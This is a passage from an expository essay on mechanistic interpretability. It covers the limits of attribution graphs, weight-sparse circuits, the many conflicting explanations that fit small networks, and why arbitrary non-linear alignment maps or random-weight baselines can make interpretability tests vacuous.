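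Sometimes the errors take up almost the whole graph. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, to write malware, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This failure is useful because anyone looking at the graph can see that the explanation is missing.

Other gaps don't appear in the error. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this because the attention patterns are frozen. For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature on option B, but not how the model determined that B was correct. Better transcoders for the MLPs wouldn't fill either gap.

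Even a transcoder with no error could produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the 18-layer model and its patched-up replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Over more layers, they differed much more. The largest transcoders, which had the smallest reconstruction errors, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. A small error term is therefore weak evidence that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the model.

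A graph's predictions about individual pairs of features were more accurate. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This supports using the graphs to find likely mechanisms, but not trusting a long chain of influences without testing it.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published success cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and when a graph made no sense, there was no claim for anyone to refute. The published explanations can still be right, but the success rate is a reason not to mistake the method for an account of Haiku as a whole, and Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that it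 is one.

### Who can check an explanation of Haiku

Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, so outsiders can look at the texts that activate a feature and dispute its label. But the two-step explanation is falsifiable mainly by Anthropic, because repeating the California swap requires access to activations inside Haiku, and Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Outsiders can only send Haiku prompts, and He and colleagues showed that inputs and outputs sometimes can't distinguish two mechanisms.

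Outsiders can test the method on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, using software Anthropic released for drawing and testing attribution graphs. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reports results from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. On a similar prompt about Dallas, Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 also activated "Texas" features before the features for saying "Austin", and it also had shortcuts. This makes the Haiku result more plausible, but a different result in Gemma wouldn't have refuted it.

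A more demanding check is to use the method on a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 small's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". An earlier study had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's replacement model matched 59% of tokens, and its graph included features related to larger numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Many such features could together produce a correct comparison, but this explanation differs from the earlier one.

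Part of the difference may come from the transcoder. Its training rewards using few features at once, which encourages narrow features that each handle a few cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem with addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a lookup table of number pairs. Their post says that transcoders can "shatter" a structure like the helix while keeping the information in it. The post also reports that error terms often block the important paths. It adds that extra training on GPT-2 brought a replacement model's outputs closer to the original's without increasing the share of influence that its features explained.

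Work in 2026 addresses two of these gaps. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, now offers graphs that also trace attention. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. They trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the risk that a trained substitute imposes its own structure. Methods that decompose the model's weights also avoid this risk. The sparsity result somewhat conflicts with the findings of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoder features clearly beat neurons on their measures, though Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons more crudely.

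### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training models to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight makes a model easier to explain because it rules out a direct connection on every input, including untested ones.

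The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that did the task with an average loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm held each part of the model outside the circuit at that part's average activity. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

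The researchers call the circuits sufficient because they still do the task when everything else is frozen. The search guarantees this, since it keeps adding or retaining parts until the circuit passes, and a circuit in a dense model also passes with enough parts. The risk was that the circuits would turn out to be large. The researchers also tested necessity by removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks fell sharply. That result was less certain in advance, since other parts of the model could have taken over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

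One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues show the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and nine connections.

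A second circuit, which counts brackets, gave a better test. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

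Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the model, and the long-list mistake appeared even in the full model, before pruning. This is good independent evidence, because the search for the circuit hadn't used these failures. The long-list result would be weak evidence alone, since many small models struggle with longer inputs. But the errors followed the strength of the averaged signal, and the comment trick is hard to guess without knowing about the averaging. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, either because they count in a similar way or because long lists are hard.

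These are still partial explanations. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the description omits have another 1,217. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues also say that freezing parts at their average value is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

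Outsiders can test the sparse models, unlike Haiku, because the researchers released the sparse models' weights, circuits and code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This extends explanation beyond a handful of tasks towards the rest of the network, though some of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

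The main objection to these sparse models is that nobody uses them. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A perfect explanation of one wouldn't show how a commercial model closes a string. In reply, they hope that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect.

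Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The bridges were trained to make the two models interchangeable, though not to pass this particular test. They also note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Using a sparse model to explain a dense one therefore has the same problem as using transcoders, because the substitute can match the original's outputs and still work differently inside.

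## An XOR network with tens of thousands of passing explanations

Several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same tests, even when researchers study the network directly rather than through a transcoder or a sparse substitute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

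There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether $x$ is 1 without $y$, or $y$ is 1 without $x$:

$$(x\lor y)\land\lnot(x\land y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(x\land\lnot y)\lor(y\land\lnot x),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The outputs always agree, but the intermediate values don't. In the first procedure, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give "at least one" = 1 and "both" = 0, so after this step nothing distinguishes them. The second procedure keeps them apart, with intermediate values of 1 and 0 in one case and 0 and 1 in the other. As a description of everything a network's first layer computes, at most one of these can be true.

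### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux and colleagues used two methods that researchers also use on larger models. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one without the other neurons and connections. A circuit passed if it got every XOR test case right.

They then tried to label each neuron in a passing circuit as a logic gate. A neuron's activity is a continuous number, so this requires a cut-off above which the neuron counts as 1. The labels passed as consistent if translating the earlier neurons into 0s and 1s and applying the gate gave the same result as running the network and translating afterwards.

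The second route was to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A mapping from algorithm to neurons passed if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for every intermediate value.

On the first route, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 passing interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. On the second, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both passed, and together they matched the network in 159 ways, not counting matches contained in larger ones.

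### One circuit, interpreted two ways

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues published the labels and cut-offs for one circuit. Its second hidden layer has two neurons, here called C and D, that feed the output. The cut-offs imply three levels of activity:

| Inputs | Activity of C | Activity of D | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | middle | middle | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | low | high | 1 |
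| (1, 1) | high | low | 0 |

If we put both cut-offs between low and middle, C is 1 when the inputs are the same, and the output neuron gets the right answer by inverting C. D is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and does not affect the output. If we instead put both cut-offs between middle and high, D is 1 when the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies D. C is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and does not affect the output. Both interpretations passed, although they contradict each other about which neuron determines the answer.

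Other labels fail. With a high cut-off for C and a low one for D, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both become C = 0 and D = 1. They need different outputs, but no gate can produce different outputs from the same values of C and D. Most candidates on this network also failed under the second route, where only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed.

The totals overstate the disagreement. This circuit's 24 passing interpretations use only six different labellings of the hidden neurons. Interpretations with the same labelling differ only on combinations of 0s and 1s that no input produces. Similarly, the four passing formulas are two formulas, each written twice with the 0s and 1s swapped. Many of the 45,500 interpretations of the main example are presumably near-duplicates too. The contradiction over C and D remains even after duplicates are removed.

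### Larger networks and busier ones

The counts rose steeply with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit interpretations and eight matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons. With five in each, it had 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 matches. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates, because in this experiment the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

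Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of passing explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each. The result is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks. But a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 passing circuits in its last few layers alone.

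### What a pass can support

Each of these explanations is falsifiable and passed a test it could have failed. But a test supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different results, and thousands of these predicted the same results. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that one of the explanations that passed is right than that any particular one is.

For some claims, it doesn't matter that many explanations pass. 85 different circuits can each be sufficient for XOR, and He and colleagues needed only one working set of heads to certify a claim of that kind. The explanations conflict when someone also claims that the network computes XOR in one particular way and not another. A complete explanation always includes that claim, so it needs tests that the competing explanations would fail.

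An explanation arguably doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, since descriptions at different levels can serve different purposes.

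That is a good defence of having several kinds of explanation, but it doesn't cover this case. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the level of description, and the explanations still conflicted. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, the two interpretations of C and D imply different results when C is changed and D is left alone. Someone who wanted to control the network would need to know which interpretation was right.

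The same experiment suggests that disabling one node at a time could reduce the number of passing explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't, as Méloux and colleagues found in their own networks, and an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only P gives the right output every time, and so does a circuit with only Q, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Disabling one node at a time breaks the tie, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues required completeness. The full model still gives the right output when either node is disabled, but each one-node circuit fails when its only node is disabled, so only the circuit with both nodes passes.

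Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria of roughly this kind. They favour causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for leaving any component out. But explanations of real models may not meet such criteria. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three of the strict tests that Shi and colleagues applied.

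Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that explanations aren't unique and ask the narrower question of whether two models use the same algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether they can distinguish the internal activity of one model's variants from the other model's. A score of 1 means they can't. On the indirect object task, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier reports that the families use different circuits. This method can test whether two models share an algorithm, but it doesn't identify the algorithm.

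### Does the problem exist in language models?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it persists. The paper proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with few connections in common. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference doesn't change it. The proof doesn't establish that such circuits describe different mechanisms, and experiments in 2026 have given conflicting results on whether they do.

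Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a series of unrelated words. When the first five words were repeated, it had to produce the word that had followed them. The researchers used an algorithm that removes a connection if removing it barely changes the model's output. In each model, they ran it three times on each of four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and three times on a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits.

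Most of the variation that made the circuits look specialized came from rerunning the search on fresh examples. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 39%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections found under every condition and added those specific to one condition. The additions helped on other words 81% to 97% as much as on the words used to find them. In the four larger models, a core of connections found under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between common and rare words worked as well as swapping it between words of similar frequency.

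To check that the method doesn't always find circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. This time, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. The researchers conclude that different circuits for the copying task describe the same computation.

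Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis, including how to search for a circuit, ablate the rest of the model and score the result. Every setting came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

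A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common one attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers. Some of the disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and only the layers named, the statements still disagreed 27% of the time. Statements about random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement between the circuits the searches found.

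Mahale also argues against Bayat Makou and colleagues that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. The circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, hardly more than their overall success rates would produce by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method, whereas Mahale changed the method. Miller and colleagues had already found that the choice of ablation partly determines what task a circuit has to do, so some of Mahale's circuits may do different tasks. Many of Mahale's circuits also performed poorly. A third had only ten connections, and circuits that small got about half the sentences right. There is little reason to expect circuits that barely do a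 task to succeed on the same sentences. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

The kappa result may also be less of a contrast than Mahale suggests. In those four Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But their average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and at those accuracies two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues call interchangeable might therefore also have a kappa near zero. The case for one shared mechanism depends on the experiments that moved connections and activity between conditions, and Mahale reports no equivalent experiments. Mahale's results show that two competent analysts could publish contradictory accounts of how GPT-2 small does the task, but not that the model has many mechanisms for it, and so far they cover only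 one model and one task.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a different kind of evidence, the effect of removing neurons. Goodfire had reported that removing a group of 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz looked for similar effects in three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons to make it practical to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

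One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on a simpler question about who the main character was. Across the three models, replacing the full group's activity made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing that of random groups never did. But the full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets that shared no neurons was enough.

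These subsets aren't necessarily rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will reverse it, so two separate sets of four are easy to find. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was small and in four of 13 where it was larger, but chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

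Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual comparison with random neurons for the wrong reason. In a model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they apparently supplied something the model needed to answer, but nothing specific to a particular capital such as Paris. The comparison with random neurons ruled out that zeroing any 12 neurons would have the same effect, but it couldn't show that these 12 carried information about the question.

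## Accounts that fit any network, trained or random

The XOR experiments showed that many explanations can fit one network. An explanation can also fit every network, in which case it passes every test but gives no information about the particular network being studied. The clearest examples come from theorems showing that any network can be rewritten as another kind of model.

### A decision tree and a kernel machine

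In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Caglar Aytekin argued that every neural network is equivalent to a decision tree, a flowchart that asks yes-or-no questions about the input and ends in a leaf that gives the output. The idea is easiest to see with ReLU neurons, like those in the ten-weight network. A ReLU neuron computes $\max(0,z)$, so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs $z$ unchanged. Once we know which neurons are on, only multiplication by fixed weights and addition remain, so the output is a linear function of the input.

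Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute XOR:

$$P=\max(0,\,x+y),\qquad Q=\max(0,\,x+y-1),\qquad \text{output}=P-2Q.$$

The tree first tests whether $x+y$ is above 0, which determines whether P is on, and then whether it is above 1, which determines whether Q is on. If both are off, the output is 0. If only P is on, it is $x+y$. If both are on, it is $2-x-y$. So (1, 0) gives 1 and (1, 1) gives 0, as XOR requires. Two neurons have four on-off combinations, which allows four leaves, but no input turns Q on while P is off, so one leaf is empty.

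Each additional neuron can double the number of leaves. Thirty neurons allow about a billion leaves, and 300 allow about $2\times10^{90}$. Most of these leaves may be empty, meaning that no input reaches them. If all 300 neurons are in one layer and receive the same two numbers, inputs can reach at most 45,151 leaves. With more numbers per input and more layers, the number of leaves that inputs can reach also becomes enormous.

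*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) shows how to build the tree from the weights of a simple ReLU network and proves that the tree and the network agree on every input. The proof doesn't require the weights to come from training, so a network with random weights also produces an exact tree.

The claim that a network is a decision tree therefore rules out nothing. A particular tree, with its numbers filled in, would be wrong about almost any other network, but its numbers are taken straight from the weights, as they would be in a printout. The tree can also hide a short explanation. The ten-weight network applies a ReLU four times, which allows 16 leaves. Ignoring ties, inputs reach only four of them, and all four have the same formula for the "left" score, $y-x$. The equivalence theorem doesn't show that the leaves agree, which is the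 useful discovery.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers a different restatement. A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing the new input $x$ with each training example $x_i$:

$$y=g\Big(\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b\Big).$$

Here $K$ measures similarity, $a_i$ is the importance of example $i$, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is an optional final function. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts to reduce the errors on the training examples. Domingos proved that as these steps shrink towards zero, the trained model approaches the form $\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)+b$, with the similarity given by

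$$K(x,x')=\int \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x')\,dt.$$

The gradient $\nabla_w y(x)$ lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output for $x$. Two inputs are similar if, over the course of training, the same changes to the weights would have moved both outputs in the same direction. In the proof, each training example changes the weights a little, which shifts the output for $x$. These shifts add up to the difference between the trained model's output and the initial model's output, $b$.

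The main objection is that in the theorem each example's importance, $a_i$, depends on the input $x$, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is fixed after training. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. With a squared-error loss, $a_i$ is the model's average error on example $i$ during training, weighted toward times when $x$ and $x_i$ were similar. Suppose the error was 4 in the first half of training and 1 in the second. Then $a_i$ is 4 for an input that resembled the example only in the first half, and 1 for an input that resembled it only in the second. Domingos replies that the coefficients still play much the same role as ordinary ones, and that they become constant if the errors move inside the kernel. But then measuring the similarity of two inputs requires the right answer for one of them, which an ordinary kernel doesn't need.

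The theorem does exclude some networks, but only by how they were trained, since a model trained in large steps or without gradient descent might not fit. Domingos draws the bolder conclusion that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. It is hard to see how, because the theorem would hold just as well for a network that did discover them. The kernel depends on the network's gradients at every stage of training, so it already contains whatever the network learned. For an untrained network, the sum is zero and the formula reduces to $y=b$, which only equates the network's output with itself.

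### A map that does the algorithm's work

Causal abstraction is meant for claims that a network follows a procedure such as "subtract the left number from the right". Neither restatement makes such a claim. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network. To find the corresponding interventions, researchers need an alignment map, an invertible function that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. They translate a layer's activations, replace one variable with its value from another input, use the inverse to translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish running.

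The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually let the map mix neurons linearly, roughly by rotating the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mixing to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, and a few further conditions hold, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that does the task.

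One condition is that different inputs produce different internal states in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with random weights. It must also be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for text, and for each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables, with at least one place to spare in each layer.

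The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested on the indirect object task illustrates the proof. Its one internal variable is the pattern of names in the sentence. In "Mary and John went out, and Mary gave a drink to", the pattern is ABAB, and the algorithm outputs the second name, John. If John gives the drink, the pattern is ABBA, and it outputs the first name, Mary. Suppose the map translates a layer into two slots, one for the pattern and one spare.

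Every sentence produces a different state, so we can give each state its own code number and have the map write that number in both slots. The pattern slot then "stores" the pattern, because the code identifies the sentence and the sentence determines the pattern. Without a swap, the map turns the two matching codes back into the original state, and the network gives its usual answer, which we assume is correct.

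We now take the sentence in which John gives the drink and replace the contents of its pattern slot with those from "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a drink to". One slot then holds the code for the Anna sentence and the other holds the code for the John sentence. No real sentence produces that pair, so we can choose which network state the map translates it back to. The algorithm would combine the pattern ABAB with the names Mary and John and output "John", so we choose a state from which the network also outputs "John". There are infinitely many such states, so every mismatched pair can have its own, which keeps the map invertible. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers algorithms with more variables.

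The proof doesn't use any information about how the network handles names. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answer and picks a network state that produces that answer.

### Perfect scores from untrained language models

The theorem matters more if people can find such non-linear maps in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as the maps.

One experiment used a small network that receives four objects, each made of four numbers, and answers "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match or if neither does. One candidate algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. With linear maps between the network and the algorithm, it fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, a pattern that previous researchers had also found. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer,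 which removed the apparent evidence about where the network keeps the two comparisons. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a randomly initialised network, where guessing would score about 50%.

Another algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, scored about 50% regardless of the map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. They are probably right, as further experiments suggested that the network's states did contain the first object. But if researchers can always attribute a low score to the map, the test can't refute any algorithm.

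Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. Before training, models of every size reached an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, though less well than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that long training had made these models' internal states harder to decode with the map. If IIA were taken as a measure of how well a model runs the algorithm, the small models would have run it perfectly before training and less well afterwards.

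The theorem covers only models that succeed at the task, because without a swap the network has to find the right answer on its own. After a swap, the map can supply the answer, which is presumably why networks that fail the task can still get a perfect IIA.

Sutter and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out sentences, so the maps hadn't simply memorised particular examples. But a non-linear map is itself a neural network. It can learn to recognise the pattern, combine it with the names and write a state that makes the language model produce the right name, and it can do this for new sentences too. A random model has no learned mechanism to find, so the map must be what generalises. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low, apparently because the maps had learned how to handle the particular names in the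 training sentences.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers had a similar argument about computers decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so if a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, we can call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", and the rock has run the program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle pointed out that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

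David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object runs a program only if, had it been in a different state, it would still have gone on to the state the program specifies. Labels that match the rock's one actual history don't show this. Chalmers then showed that this requirement is too weak, because adding a clock and a dial to the rock would satisfy it for simple automata. He therefore also required the program's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

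Interchange interventions seem designed to meet Chalmers's first requirement, because each swap tests what the network would have done if one variable had been different. The theorem relies on the fact that the map determines which internal state counts as "the same, but with a different pattern", and can first compute what answer that state should lead to. Chalmers's second requirement would rule this out, because each slot in the proof depends on the whole layer, so the algorithm's variables don't correspond to separate parts of the network. An older definition of causal abstraction required separate sets of neurons. Researchers had good reason to relax it, since real networks don't seem to keep each variable in its own neurons.

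Putnam also considered objects with inputs and outputs, and argued that any such object implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Sutter and colleagues proved something very close to this about networks. If any map is allowed, claiming that a network runs a certain algorithm adds little to claiming that it gives the right answers, which anyone could check without looking inside the network.

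### What it costs to restrict the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't look up an arbitrary sentence and return an arbitrary state, so the proof no longer works. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their score broadly followed the model's progress on the task, as it should in a useful test.

The restriction to linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, although this may count as linear under a looser definition that allows multidimensional features. If a network does store something non-linearly, the linear test may reject a correct explanation. Researchers can't use the test to find out whether the storage is linear, because the test assumes that it is. Linear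 maps also occasionally scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may add something that the model lacks.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results give some support to this. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of the larger model's training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Training apparently put the information into a form that a simpler map could use.

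Nobody has a principled way to set the complexity penalty, which requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies another layer. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical number, from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn the property itself, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses it. Proposed remedies included measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never resolved the dispute. A complexity penalty also assumes that networks store information in simple ways, so it could fail to distinguish a network that stores information in a complicated way from one that doesn't store it at all.

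The remaining reply is to require that the map also work on new kinds of interventions, such as swaps between sentences with unfamiliar names. This can't rule out every trick map, because the theorem guarantees a map that passes all the swaps, old and new. The new swaps help only if researchers settle on the map before running them, so that the results are independent evidence.

Even then, they have to assume they know which new cases a real mechanism should cover. Anyone who understands the ABAB rule can apply it to any names, but a network might treat common and rare names differently. A map that was correct for common names would then fail on rare ones, but that wouldn't show the algorithm was wrong about the common ones.

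*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests treating any such restriction as an assumption that researchers should report, rather than a discovery about the network. That seems right, and it also gives critics something definite to dispute. The claim that an algorithm aligns with the network under some map is nearly empty, whereas the claim that it aligns under a linear map, fixed in advance, on names not used in the fitting could easily be false.

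### The same analysis on a network that learned nothing

Researchers can ask whether their method would have succeeded on any network without first settling how networks store information. The dead salmon in the paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put one in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found that a standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

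The equivalent for neural networks is to run the whole analysis on a copy with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with BERT, an older language model from Google, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, though those correlations should disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with some success. This may not be luck, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe could learn that the activations for "awful" indicate a negative review.

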